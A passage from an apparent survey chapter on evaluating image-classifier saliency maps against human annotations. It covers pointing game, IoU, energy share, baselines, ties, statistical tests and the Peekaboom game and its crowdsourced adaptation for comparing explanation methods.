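The map in the worked example covers the object well but has a stray peak in one corner. It fails the pointing game, which uses only the location of the highest value. For energy share, the corner puts a fifth of the total outside the object, and the low values around the edge put another fifth there. Top-K overlap counts the corner as one wrong cell out of four, whatever its value. IoU at a threshold of 10 counts the corner as one extra cell, and at a threshold of 15 the map also loses the object's two weaker cells.

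A map with the opposite fault reverses the order. Suppose a method assigns 85 to one central cell and 1 to each of the other fifteen. The map scores a hit in the pointing game and has an energy share of 0.88, but its IoU is 0.25 at every threshold, because thresholding keeps either one cell of the object or the entire image.

Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal with real maps. They compared a plain version of their method with a contrastive one, which subtracts whatever evidence also counts against the category. In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, the contrastive version scored 85.1% and the plain version 79.3%. On ImageNet, where the task was to draw a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, the contrastive version had an error rate of 57.0%, against 38.7% for the plain version. The datasets differ, but Zhang and colleagues convincingly attribute the reversal to the contrastive maps usually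 highlighting only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to point at it but not to outline it.

### Rank correlation with a graded map

The scores so far treat the reference as a region with an inside and an outside. Click maps and gaze maps have many levels, and researchers often compare them with saliency maps by rank correlation, a statistic that the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. They rank all $n$ pixels by importance in each map and take the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each pixel. If there are no ties,

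$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Rank correlation gives every pixel the same weight, including unimportant ones. Suppose people rank four parts of a picture of a dog in the order muzzle, ears, flank, grass. A saliency map that swaps the muzzle and the ears has a correlation of 0.80 with the human order, and so does a map that swaps only the flank and the grass. In a photograph where the dog fills a tenth of the frame, nine tenths of the ranked pixels are background, so the order a method gives them can change its score a lot. The size of the saliency values also has no effect, so a map with one sharp peak can score the same as one that slopes gently.

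### What "accuracy" means here

None of these formulas includes the model, so "accuracy" here means agreement with an annotator. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports the pointing game, energy share and IoU, but tests faithfulness separately because these metrics leave out the model.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the word "faithfulness" loosely in *SL-CBM*, where they count overlap with annotated outlines as a measure of "locality faithfulness". They multiply their overlap scores by the model's classification accuracy, which reflects whether the answers were right but not what they depended on. One of the scores divides the overlap by the highlighted area alone, so a single highlighted pixel inside the outline would get the maximum score before that multiplication.

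The accuracy of an object detector is different from the localisation accuracy of its explanations. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) describes a detector's task as finding "what objects are where", and the detector outputs a set of labelled boxes. Comparing those boxes with annotated ones tests the model's answers, while comparing a saliency map with the annotated boxes tests an explanation of those answers. A detector that relies on the water can still draw a perfect box around a boat, so its detection accuracy can be high even when the localisation accuracy of its saliency map is low.

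### When finding the object is the goal

Weakly supervised object localisation uses the same maps to locate objects rather than to explain the network. Drawing boxes on training images is expensive, so researchers train a network on image labels alone and then try to extract each object's position from it. The annotation is the correct answer in this task, so a map that highlights a shortcut instead of the object is wrong, even if it correctly shows what the network relied on.

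The usual procedure is to threshold the map at $\tau$, draw the tightest box around the largest connected patch, and count a success if that box has an IoU of at least $\delta$ with the annotated box $B$. Over $N$ images,

$$\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{box}(s^{(n)},\tau),\,B^{(n)}\big) \ge \delta\right]$$

The worked map does very well on this score. At a threshold of 13, the largest patch consists of the cells with 18, 16 and 14, and the tightest box around them matches the human box exactly. The stray corner cell, which made the map fail the pointing game, does not affect this score.

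After CAM set the baseline in 2016, papers reported steady progress, with accuracy on a dataset of bird photographs rising from 49.4% to 62.3%. Choe, Oh and colleagues argued in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) that much of this progress was illusory, partly because of the threshold. Some newer methods spread importance over more of the object, so a fixed threshold of 20% produced bigger boxes, but CAM's boxes were about as good when each method used its own best threshold. Researchers had also tuned their methods with different amounts of box data, sometimes on the test images.

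Choe and colleagues scored each method at its best threshold and gave every method the same labelled images for tuning. CAM averaged 63.8% over three datasets and three networks. The five later methods ranged from 1.1 points below CAM to 0.2 points above it. A simple network trained directly on the tuning images reached 75.7%.

For references with outlines, they recommend pixel average precision, which, unlike IoU, doesn't require choosing an arbitrary threshold. It lowers the threshold step by step and averages the precision (the share of kept pixels that are on the object) as more of the object is included. On the worked map, precision is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 as the four object cells are added, so the score is 0.68. People who evaluate explanations could use this score too.

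The pass mark $\delta$ also hides how closely a box fits. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) cites a method whose mean IoU on the bird photographs was 73.12%, even though its box accuracy of 98.45% makes the problem look solved. Boxes with IoUs of 1% and 49.9% both count as failures. In the extended version of their paper, Choe and colleagues average the results for pass marks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

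They also show why a correct map of the evidence can fail at localisation. Suppose a map gives each patch of a photograph the true probability that a picture containing such a patch is labelled "duck". Photographs of ducks show a lot of water and not many feet, so water can get a higher value than feet. Any threshold low enough to keep the feet then keeps the water too. Perfect localisation by thresholding is possible only if

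$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})} \ge 1$$

and the same holds for every other pair of object and background patches. Choe and colleagues suggest adding pictures of water without ducks to the training set, which would lower the value of water. For someone who wants to find ducks, that repairs a fault. For someone who wants to know what the original classifier had learned, the map was already correct.

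### Sorting cases by overlap and correctness

A single average does not show which images went wrong or how. Boggust and colleagues designed Shared Interest to help people find those images. It adds two scores to IoU. Ground truth coverage, $|S \cap G|/|G|$, is the share of the reference that the map highlights, and saliency coverage, $|S \cap G|/|S|$, is the share of the highlighted area that lies in the reference. At a threshold of 10 the worked map scores 1.00 and 0.80 on these, and at 15 it scores 0.50 and 0.67. Combining the scores with whether the prediction was right gives eight cases:

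| Where the map falls | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matches the reference (high IoU) | Human aligned | Confuser |
| On part of the reference (high saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage) | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| On the reference and its surroundings (high ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage) | Context dependent | Context confusion |
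| Mostly elsewhere (low IoU) | Sufficient context | Distractor |

In one "sufficient context" image, the classifier correctly predicted "snowmobile" and the map highlighted a helmet. In a "confuser" image, the map covered the object but the classifier predicted "motor scooter" where the label was "moped", so the label may be wrong rather than the model.

Boggust and colleagues had a dermatologist use the system for 30 minutes to examine a melanoma classifier. Some maps extended past the edge of the lesion, which the dermatologist found interesting rather than alarming because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented area. Others highlighted artefacts that appeared only in the benign photographs. Enough maps highlighted irrelevant regions that the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." This is one person's reaction, but it shows why sorting is useful, since low overlap had a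 medical explanation in some images and revealed a shortcut in others.

The case names describe the model, but they are accurate only if the saliency map is faithful to it. Boggust and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate problem.

### Averaging over a whole dataset

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan evaluate a model by averaging its IoU or pointing game scores over all the images in a dataset. To test this, they put a small coloured square in the corner of images of handwritten digits and trained two networks, one with colours that always matched the digit and one with random colours. On test images with matching colours, the networks had similar accuracies, 99.6% and 98.1%, but very different pointing game scores. The saliency map's peak fell on the digit in 4.8% of images for the first network and 69.9% for the second. When the researchers randomised the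 colours, the first network's accuracy dropped to 46.1%, which confirmed without a saliency map that it had relied on colour.

Localisation accuracy can depend on which region is chosen as the reference. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of a network to recognise smiles in portraits, each with 92% to 93% accuracy. With the mouth as the reference, they scored 84%, 0.2% and 39% in the pointing game. The second network's maps peaked on the nose in more than half of the images. A smile changes much of the face, so a low score against the mouth does not prove that a network is using irrelevant features.

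IoU also depends on the explanation method. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 across 195 ImageNet classifiers with gradient maps, and from 0.1 to 0.6 across the 150 to which the researchers could apply Grad-CAM. IoU and the pointing game ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.902). Averages over thousands of images can agree even when the two scores disagree about many individual maps, so this result is consistent with the worked example. Some of the most accurate classifiers had low alignment, and some well-aligned ones were inaccurate.

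### Which score suits which question

| Score | Worked map | Question it suits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Miss | Is the single most important point on the object? | Everything except the peak |
| Energy share | 0.60 | How much of the total importance is on the object? | How the importance is spread within the object |
| Top-K overlap | 0.75 | Do the highest-ranked pixels fill the object? | The size of the values, and the order below the top K |
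| IoU | 0.80 or 0.40 | Does the highlighted region have the object's position and extent? | Differences in importance among the pixels it keeps |
| Pixel average precision | 0.68 | Do object pixels rank above background pixels? | The size of the values |
| Box accuracy | Success at threshold 13 | Can the map produce a usable box? | The object's shape, and how narrowly a box passes or fails |
| Rank correlation | Needs a graded reference | Do the map and people put all the pixels in a similar order? | The size of the values, and which pixels people care about |
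| Shared Interest cases | Depends on the threshold and the prediction | Which images should someone inspect, and for what fault? | Whether the map is faithful |

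## Baselines, map resolution and other conditions of a fair comparison

A localisation score depends on the explanation method, but also on object size, where photographers place objects in the frame, and how the software treats ties and negative values. Some of these effects are large enough to reverse a ranking of methods, so researchers can compute the score correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

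### Large objects in the middle of the frame

If the human reference covers half of an image, a random point hits it half the time. This is typical of ImageNet. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured it in *Corner Cases* using the annotated boxes of the validation set. Their size score for a class is the average fraction of the image that the box covers, and it is about 0.5 across the dataset. Their centre score is one minus the distance from the box's centre to the image's centre, taking the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. Most classes score high on it, and objects rarely sit in the corners.

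A fixed dot in the middle of the frame does well in the pointing game. Zhang and colleagues found that it hit 69.5% of the time on PASCAL VOC and 27.7% on COCO, where scenes are more crowded. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit, scored 68.1% on PASCAL VOC with one of their networks, slightly worse than the dot.

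A simple correction rescales a method's accuracy $A$ by the accuracy $B$ of the dot:

$$A' = \frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

Zhang and colleagues' best method scored 85.1% on the full PASCAL VOC set and 72.3% on the harder images, where the dot scored only 42.6%. Rescaled relative to the dot, both of the method's scores are about 0.51, so by this measure it did as well on the hard images as on the full set.

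A sharp fall in score on small objects is the usual sign of this problem. The remedy is to report the dot's score beside every method's score and to break the results down by object size. However, a map that misses a small object may be correctly showing that the classifier used the background. When Fatima and colleagues painted the objects out of photographs, a classifier tended to still name the class more often for classes with small, off-centre objects, although the correlation was weak.

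Size affects energy share too. *CBM-Bench* (2026) tests classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a wing. It reports modest energy shares even for concepts the classifiers predict accurately, especially where the outlined parts are small. The size of the parts could partly explain these modest shares, so dividing each share by the score of a uniform map would help.

### Ties at the maximum

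LIME and KernelSHAP both give every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so at least one whole superpixel shares the map's highest value. KernelSHAP estimates each superpixel's average contribution across many combinations with the others. Quantus, a software package for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies inside the reference.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measured how much this rule matters, using 565 ImageNet photographs with pixel-accurate outlines and three networks. The median tied region for LIME and KernelSHAP had between 1,011 and 1,104 pixels, about 2% of the image. For most other methods it was a single pixel. The researchers then recomputed the pointing game in two ways. They first calculated the expected hit rate for one pixel drawn at random from the tied region, which is the share of that region inside the outline.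 They then averaged every map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels and played the game again. Each entry below gives the hit rate (%) under the software's rule, with one random pixel, and on the common grid:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 96.1 / 83.3 / 90.3 | 95.4 / 82.6 / 89.4 | 96.5 / 82.5 / 91.2 |
| LIME | 89.7 / 69.3 / 78.6 | 97.2 / 82.6 / 89.9 | 92.6 / 72.9 / 84.4 |
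| LRP-γ | 87.3 / 87.3 / 96.8 | 69.2 / 69.2 / 90.8 | 84.2 / 84.2 / 95.8 |
| LRP-ε | 83.4 / 83.4 / 90.4 | 83.2 / 83.2 / 90.6 | 77.5 / 77.5 / 88.0 |
| Grad-CAM | not tested | 83.0 / 82.3 / 92.0 | 87.3 / 86.2 / 95.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | not tested | 82.3 / 81.5 / 92.4 | 83.4 / 82.7 / 94.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.6 / 70.6 / 83.5 | 78.2 / 78.2 / 91.5 | 78.9 / 78.9 / 91.9 |
| Plain gradient | 36.1 / 36.1 / 38.2 | 73.8 / 73.8 / 81.2 | 55.6 / 55.6 / 63.0 |
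| Routing Game (the paper's own) | 82.5 / 82.5 / 88.8 | 73.6 / 73.6 / 87.3 | 76.3 / 76.3 / 91.2 |

On ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP leads LRP-γ by 8.8 points under the software's rule but trails it by 4.0 when one pixel is drawn. On ResNet-50, the same change turns a 9.2-point lead over Grad-CAM into a 3.7-point deficit. On the common grid, no superpixel method leads on any network. LRP-γ comes first on ViT-B/16 and Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16, while Grad-CAM, the related LayerCAM and LRP-γ are almost level on ResNet-50.

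The grid also raises the scores of noisy, fine-grained maps. LRP-γ rises from 69.2% to 90.8% on VGG-16, presumably because its highest pixel often falls just outside an object that its other high values cover. The usual pointing game therefore scored patchy maps too high and noisy ones too low.

The researchers had an interest in the outcome, since KernelSHAP had beaten their own method under the software's rule. But their method doesn't come first on the common grid either, so the analysis is more credible.

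Scores on the common grid are comparable with each other but not with single-pixel scores. TIBAV, a method for transformers whose maps already have one value per 16-by-16 patch, scores 87.8% both under the software's rule and on the grid, but 78.4% when one random pixel is used. Apparently the highest-scoring cell still counts as a hit if any part of it touches the object, so every method gets the same 256-pixel tolerance.

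The method of enlarging a coarse map also matters. TIBAV's maps and Grad-CAM's maps on VGG-16 both start as 14 by 14 grids. The researchers enlarged TIBAV's maps by copying each value into a block, which creates ties, and Grad-CAM's by smooth interpolation, which mostly doesn't. A published pointing-game score should come with the map's original grid size, the enlargement method, any blurring and the typical number of tied pixels. Shrinking the fine maps to the coarsest grid in the comparison is safer than enlarging the coarse ones.

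### Thresholds, negative values and tuning

No single threshold suits every image. For the radar images in *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), a threshold of 45% of the map's maximum gave a good box for one image, but other values worked better for others.

The best threshold varies between methods too. When Zhang and colleagues tuned it for each method on separate images, it was 5.0 times the map's mean for gradients and 1.0 times for CAM. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* points out that choosing the threshold with true boxes overestimates performance in real use, where no boxes are available, while automatic thresholds underestimate it. Researchers should report which images they used to choose the threshold and give scores at several other thresholds.

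Many methods also produce negative values, which mark evidence against the class. Suppose a map for "dog" puts +6 on the dog, +2 on the grass and −8 on a cat. If the software drops negative values, the map hits the dog in the pointing game and has an energy share of 6/8, or 0.75. If it takes absolute values, as the evaluation in *Playing the Network Backward* does, the peak moves to the cat and the energy share falls to 6/16, or 0.38. Absolute values make sense for plain gradients, where the sign only shows which direction of change raises the score. When the sign separates evidence for the class from evidence against it, it is better to score only the positive values and report the absolute-value result as well.

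An explanation method's own settings can matter more than any of the conditions above. On the same ViT-B/16 network, the Routing Game's energy share was 0.509 at its default settings and 0.711 at the settings that localised best on 50 separate images. The change worsened its deletion score, where lower is better, from 6.97 to 7.48. The researchers tried 672 settings for the Routing Game on this network and only one for KernelSHAP. On PASCAL VOC, they retuned the competing methods but not their own, and it kept its lead (0.459 against 0.413 for TIBAV). A paper should still report the number of settings tried for each method and the score at the defaults.

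### Several objects, and the class to explain

The pointing game accepts a hit on any object of the class, so a hit is easy to get in a photograph of thirty sheep, where the flock may fill much of the frame. The usual hard subset doesn't solve this problem because, as *There and Back Again* (2020) explains, its size limit applies to all the objects of a class together, which excludes a large flock of small sheep. IoU, by contrast, penalizes a map that locates only some of the objects. A map that perfectly outlines one of two equal-sized dogs gets 0.5 against both dogs together and 1.0 against the dog it outlines. Researchers can report images with a single object separately and, for the rest, the share of objects that the map locates.

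Evaluators must also choose which class to explain. Zhang and colleagues gave each method the true label. *Playing the Network Backward* did the same, even for a photograph of a kuvasz (a white sheepdog) that the network classified as an English setter. The resulting map shows the support for a class that the network did not predict. If evaluators explain the predicted class instead, the annotation may outline the wrong object, as when the network predicts "ball" for a photograph of a dog with a ball and the annotation outlines the dog. Reporting results separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images is clearest. A comparison of two networks can use the images that both classify correctly, as long as the paper reports how many remain.

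Sometimes the network has no class that matches the annotation. For its PASCAL VOC test, *Playing the Network Backward* explained the class "sorrel", a chestnut horse, wherever the annotators had outlined any horse. It left out people because ImageNet has no suitable class.

### Maps that cover part of the object

*Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) compared nine explanation methods on one ResNet-50 network, using object masks from three datasets. On underwater photographs, KernelSHAP had a localisation accuracy of 0.90 but an average IoU of only 0.29, which shows that a method can point to the right place almost every time and still leave out most of the object. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM had a localisation accuracy of 0.94 and an average IoU of 0.70.

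Somani and Prasad also measured what share of the mask each map covered and what share of the highlighted area fell outside the mask, called spill. Grad-CAM covered only 50% to 60% of the object on PASCAL VOC, while LIME and SHAP often had a spill of 30% or more. The masks came from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, instead of human outlines. This is a weakness because the procedure prompts SAM2 with points from the saliency maps. If a map highlights the wrong object, SAM2 may outline that object and inflate the map's score.

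Coverage and spill are still worth reporting because IoU doesn't distinguish missing part of the object from including background. A map that highlights 40% of the object and nothing else has an IoU of 0.40, and so does a map that highlights the whole object plus an area of background 1.5 times its size. The second map is harder to defend, whereas the first may be faithful to a classifier that recognises aeroplanes by their wings. Somani and Prasad agree that incomplete maps can be faithful.

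### Consistency of the rankings

Even with all these conditions fixed, a score is of little use for choosing a method if the ranking changes from image to image. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested this with a technique from psychology. They built mosaics of four photographs, two of a target class and two of other classes, and measured the share of a map's positive importance that fell on the target photographs. They then treated each mosaic as a judge ranking the explanation methods and calculated how well the judges agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

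$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means random ones. With ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, 0.71 for mosaics from all of ImageNet and 0.25 for two similar breeds of mountain dog. With VGG-11, the values were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14. The ranking of methods is thus fairly stable when the network can easily tell the classes apart, and close to random when it can't. An average over thousands of images may be steady even at a low alpha, but the method with the best average will often not be the best for a particular image.

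Fresz and colleagues also checked whether different methods score poorly on the same images. On the cat and car images they mostly did not, and the highest rank correlation between two methods was 0.54. A low score on one of these images therefore reflects the explanation method more than the image.

High agreement doesn't show that a score measures the right thing. On the mountain dogs, the positive share of the importance on the target photographs had an alpha of 0.98. B-cos, one of the methods compared, produces hardly any negative values, so it will rank near the top on this score wherever it places importance. The judges were probably agreeing about how much negative importance each method tends to produce.

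Rankings of models can also change with the explanation method. *CBM-Bench* ranked six models by energy share under three explanation methods. The average rank correlation between the rankings was 0.62 on one dataset but only 0.16 and 0.10 on the other two. Six models are too few for precise correlations, but anyone who ranks models by localisation should repeat the ranking with a second explanation method.

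### Four controls

None of the following controls uses the model's response to the image being scored. Researchers should enlarge, threshold and score each one in the same way as the real maps.

| Control | How to make it | What accounts for its score |
|---|---|---|
| Centre map | Use the same central blob for every image | The position of the objects |
| Random map | Generate noise on the same grid as the real maps, many times per image | The size of the objects |
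| Borrowed map | Use the method's map for another image of the same class | The usual position of the class and the usual shape of the method's maps |
| Segmenter's mask | Run an object segmenter that has no connection to the model | Finding objects, with no information about the model |

For the centre map, *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives pixel $(i,j)$ of an $M \times M$ image the value

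$$C_{i,j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(i-\frac{M-1}{2}\right)^2+\left(j-\frac{M-1}{2}\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with $M = 224$ and $\sigma = M/4$. If researchers could try every threshold, the width $\sigma$ would not affect the boxes drawn from this map, since some threshold would give a centred square of any size. In practice they try a fixed list of thresholds, so each width produces different boxes and a different score. The width also changes the energy share directly, so it belongs in the paper.

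A video study shows why the random map is necessary. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) counted a hit when the most important frame of an instructional video fell within the step that annotators had marked. Random maps scored 50.3%, 44.3% and 52.0% for networks of three sizes, while Layer-CAM scored 37.0%, 17.7% and 20.3%. READ, the new method, scored highest at 59.3%, 53.3% and 58.3%, only 6 to 9 points above the random maps. The random scores differ by almost 8 points even though random maps don't depend on the network, so one random map per video is too noisy a baseline. Averaging over many random maps, or calculating the expected score exactly, removes the noise. The centre control scored 7.3%, which suggests that the middle of a video or image isn't always the best fixed guess. The average of the human references for other images is a stronger one.

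The most direct test of whether a method responds to the image is to score it again using maps borrowed from other images of the same class. If a method scores 65% with its own maps and 60% with borrowed ones, most of its score comes from where objects of that class usually appear.

The segmenter is the hardest control for an explanation method to beat. When Somani and Prasad used a combination of saliency maps to prompt SAM2, the resulting masks reached an average IoU of 78.4% on PASCAL VOC, close to the 79.4% of a network trained on full outlines. They attribute this to SAM2's ability to correct the maps, not to the maps. If a segmenter outscores every explanation method, the score rewards finding objects, but the explanations aren't necessarily bad. A segmenter can also serve as a control in a guessing game, where it chooses which regions to reveal.

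### Comparing two methods on the same images

Some images are easy for almost any method, so the comparison should use the difference between two methods on each image. For hits and misses, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the images on which the methods disagree. If method A alone hits on $b$ images and method B alone hits on $c$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

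Suppose A hits on 430 of 500 images and B on 420. If $b = 40$ and $c = 30$, the statistic is 81/70, or 1.16, and $p \approx 0.28$. If $b = 12$ and $c = 2$, it is 81/14, or 5.79, and $p \approx 0.02$. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a reader can't calculate the p-value from them alone.

For energy share and other continuous scores, *Playing the Network Backward* uses a paired bootstrap. The researchers calculate the difference between two methods on every image, then draw 10,000 samples of images with replacement and average the differences in each. They shift these averages to centre on zero. The $p$-value is the share of shifted averages at least as far from zero as the observed average difference. If an image contributes several objects, they should be drawn together because they are not independent.

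Testing many methods against the best one will produce some false differences by chance. Holm's correction limits these by comparing the smallest of the $m$ $p$-values with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first $p$-value that exceeds its threshold.

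## Peekaboom, and the version in which an explanation method plays

In Peekaboom, the two-player online game that inspired Clicktionary, a revealer uncovers parts of an image and a guesser tries to name what it shows. If the guesser succeeds after seeing very little, the revealer probably chose informative parts. Researchers later gave the revealer's role to an explanation method and used the guesser's success to measure how recognisable the highlighted parts were. Unlike a localisation score, a guessing game doesn't need a region that people marked in advance.

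### How two people play

von Ahn, Liu and Blum (2006), in *Peekaboom*, wanted to know which pixels in millions of images belong to which object, so that others could train computer vision systems on the data. Collections of this kind then held a few thousand images at best. They doubted that volunteers would annotate millions of images out of helpfulness, so they built a game that people would play for fun.

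Peekaboom pairs two strangers. One, called Boom, sees an image and a related word, such as "cow", while the other, called Peek, sees a blank screen. Each time Boom clicks on the image, the part within 20 pixels of the click appears on Peek's screen. Peek types guesses, which Boom can see and mark as hot or cold. When Peek types the right word, both players get 50 points, swap roles and move on to another image. They can also skip a difficult image for no points. The words come from the ESP Game, an earlier project in which two strangers score when they independently type the same label for an image.

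Boom has a reason to be selective. If the picture contains a car and a dog and the word is "dog", uncovering the car will encourage wrong guesses, and the players have only four minutes to get through as many images as they can. But the pressure is indirect, because the reward is 50 points whether Boom uncovers three circles or thirty, and an extra circle on the dog takes only as long as a click. The area uncovered by the end of a round was enough for Peek to guess the word, but a smaller area might have been enough too.

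Boom has two other ways to help. Suppose the word is "trunk" and the visible circles show part of an elephant. Peek could reasonably guess "elephant", "tusk" or "ear". Boom can right-click the trunk to "ping" it, which makes ripples appear at that point on Peek's screen. Boom can also press a hint button to tell Peek how the word relates to the picture: as a noun for something in it, a noun for something connected with it, a verb, or text that appears in it. A correct guess after a hint earns 25 extra points. Von Ahn and colleagues encouraged hints, which most games penalize, because hints reveal which words don't name a visible object.

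Pings and hints make the data richer, but they make the uncovered area a less reliable measure of how much of the image a person needs to see to recognize the object. A player who has received a ping on the trunk and a hint that the word is a noun knows more than the visible pixels show, so the area that was enough for that player might not be enough for someone who sees only the pixels.

### Checking the players and merging their plays

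Two friends playing together could tell each other the words. To make this harder, the server matched waiting players only every ten seconds and did not pair people with similar internet addresses. It also mixed in seed images, whose answers the researchers had checked by hand. Players who kept clicking on the wrong parts of these images or failing to guess their words went on a blacklist, and the researchers discarded all their data, past and future.

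When an odd number of people wanted to play, a program took the empty place. As Peek, it gave the right answer only after the human player had uncovered the area that an earlier player had uncovered. As Boom, it replayed the clicks from an earlier game, so the human player saw parts of the image in an order fixed before the round began. A saliency map can also provide such an order.

To turn the plays into boxes, von Ahn and colleagues counted how many plays had uncovered each pixel, kept the pixels that at least two had uncovered, grouped neighbouring pixels into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. An image with the word "eyes" could get two boxes. The threshold doesn't rise with the number of plays, so the boxes would tend to grow as more people played an image. With two plays, the method keeps only the area they share, but with twenty it keeps nearly everything anyone uncovered,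 except for stray clicks.

For pings, the researchers picked one at random and used it as a pointer to the object, because averaging the pings for "eyes" could give a point on the nose.

### What a month of play produced

Between 1 August and 1 September 2005, 14,153 people, counted by user account, played Peekaboom and completed 1,122,998 successful rounds. Since each round has two players, this averages about 159 images per person, or a little over an hour of play. More than 90% of the players played on more than one day.

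Von Ahn and colleagues tested the boxes on 50 randomly chosen image-word pairs that at least two pairs of players had completed. Each word was a noun that referred to a single object in the picture. Four volunteers drew a box around each object, and the researchers picked one of the four boxes at random and measured its intersection over union with the Peekaboom box. The mean was 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.109 and a minimum of 0.552. A box placed inside another, with sides 87% as long, has about the same overlap as the mean.

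That is close agreement for data collected without asking for boxes. It would be easier to interpret if the researchers had also reported how much the volunteers' boxes overlapped with each other, as a ceiling. They could have calculated this from the four boxes they had for each image.

Three raters judged the pointers on 50 images chosen in the same way, and all three said every pointer was inside the object. With no errors in 50 images, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

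Both tests concern the object's position, and neither checks whether a new viewer could recognise the object from the uncovered area. Das and colleagues later ran that kind of check on the partly sharpened images in VQA-HAT.

### Giving Boom's role to an explanation method

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, adapted the game to compare explanation methods. They argued that only people can judge whether an explanation is interpretable to people, but they didn't want to rely on workers' opinions of saliency maps. In their version, the explanation method is Boom, a crowd worker is Peek, and each answer is simply right or wrong. A round goes as follows:

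1. The explanation method produces a saliency map for a trained classifier and one image, and the software ranks the pixels from most to least important.
2. The worker sees only the top 5% of the pixels. Below them are the correct label, several wrong labels chosen at random, and an "I don't know" button.
3. If the worker picks the correct label, the software records the exposure rate, which is the fraction of the image's pixels on display, and moves on to another image.
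4. If the worker picks a wrong label or "I don't know", the software shows more pixels in ranked order and asks again. The exposure rates in the examples that Lu and colleagues show are 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 75%.
5. If the worker still answers "I don't know" when the whole image is visible, the round ends.

In a 224 by 224 pixel image, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, the area of two Peekaboom circles. With a Grad-CAM map, those pixels would form one or two patches, perhaps showing an eye and some fur. With a plain gradient map, many would be scattered dots.

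This version has no pings, hints, or hot and cold signals, so the worker has only the pixels and the list of labels. Boom also can't react to guesses. In Peekaboom, a player who sees Peek guess "rock" can uncover a leg next, but a saliency map fixes the order of reveal before the first guess. In this respect, the method resembles the program that replayed recorded clicks.

The incentives changed too. Workers received a fixed payment for a batch of 20 rounds, and a wrong answer only revealed more pixels. *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (2024) uses a similar gradual reveal to collect labels for image features, but gives players fewer points the more of the image they reveal.

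Lu and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and plain gradients, all applied to a ResNet-50 network, along with a baseline that ranks pixels at random. They used two sets of photographs. For Food101, they took ten images from each of 30 common food classes. For Animal95, they took ten images of each of 95 kinds of animal from OpenImages, a large public collection, and left out pictures that contained more than one kind.

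With five ways of ranking the pixels, this gave 1,500 combinations of image and method for food and 4,750 for animals. Workers on two platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk and the Japanese site Lancers, judged each combination ten times. About 3,200 workers took part, each judging 20 randomly assigned combinations for 50 US cents or 40 yen. If all of them had been paid in dollars, the wages would have totalled about $1,600, a modest sum for more than 60,000 judgements.

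### The area under the accuracy-exposure curve

The answers for each method form an accuracy-exposure curve, which plots the proportion of correct answers against the exposure rate. Lu and colleagues summarise it by the area underneath. If the exposure rates are $r_1 = 0, r_2, \ldots, r_n = 1$ in increasing order and $a_i$ is the accuracy at $r_i$, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_{i-1})(a_i + a_{i-1})$$

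Each term is the area of one strip under the curve, with a straight line joining neighbouring points. Suppose the accuracies are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 at exposure rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The three strips have areas of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.45, so the total is 0.65. A method that let everyone recognise the image from a few pixels would score close to 1.

A round ends with the first correct answer, so it is natural to draw the curve by counting that worker as correct at every higher exposure rate. If every worker succeeds by the time the whole image is visible, and successes are spread evenly between neighbouring exposure rates, the area under the curve is one minus the average exposure rate at which workers succeed. In the example, workers need 35% of the pixels on average, so the area is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

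The score gives little weight to the start of the game, where methods may differ most. Exposure rates above 50% contribute 0.45 of the 0.65 in the example. If two methods have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2 when 5% of the pixels are visible, but the same accuracy at 10% and above, their areas differ by only 0.03. Accuracy at low exposure rates is therefore worth reporting alongside the area.

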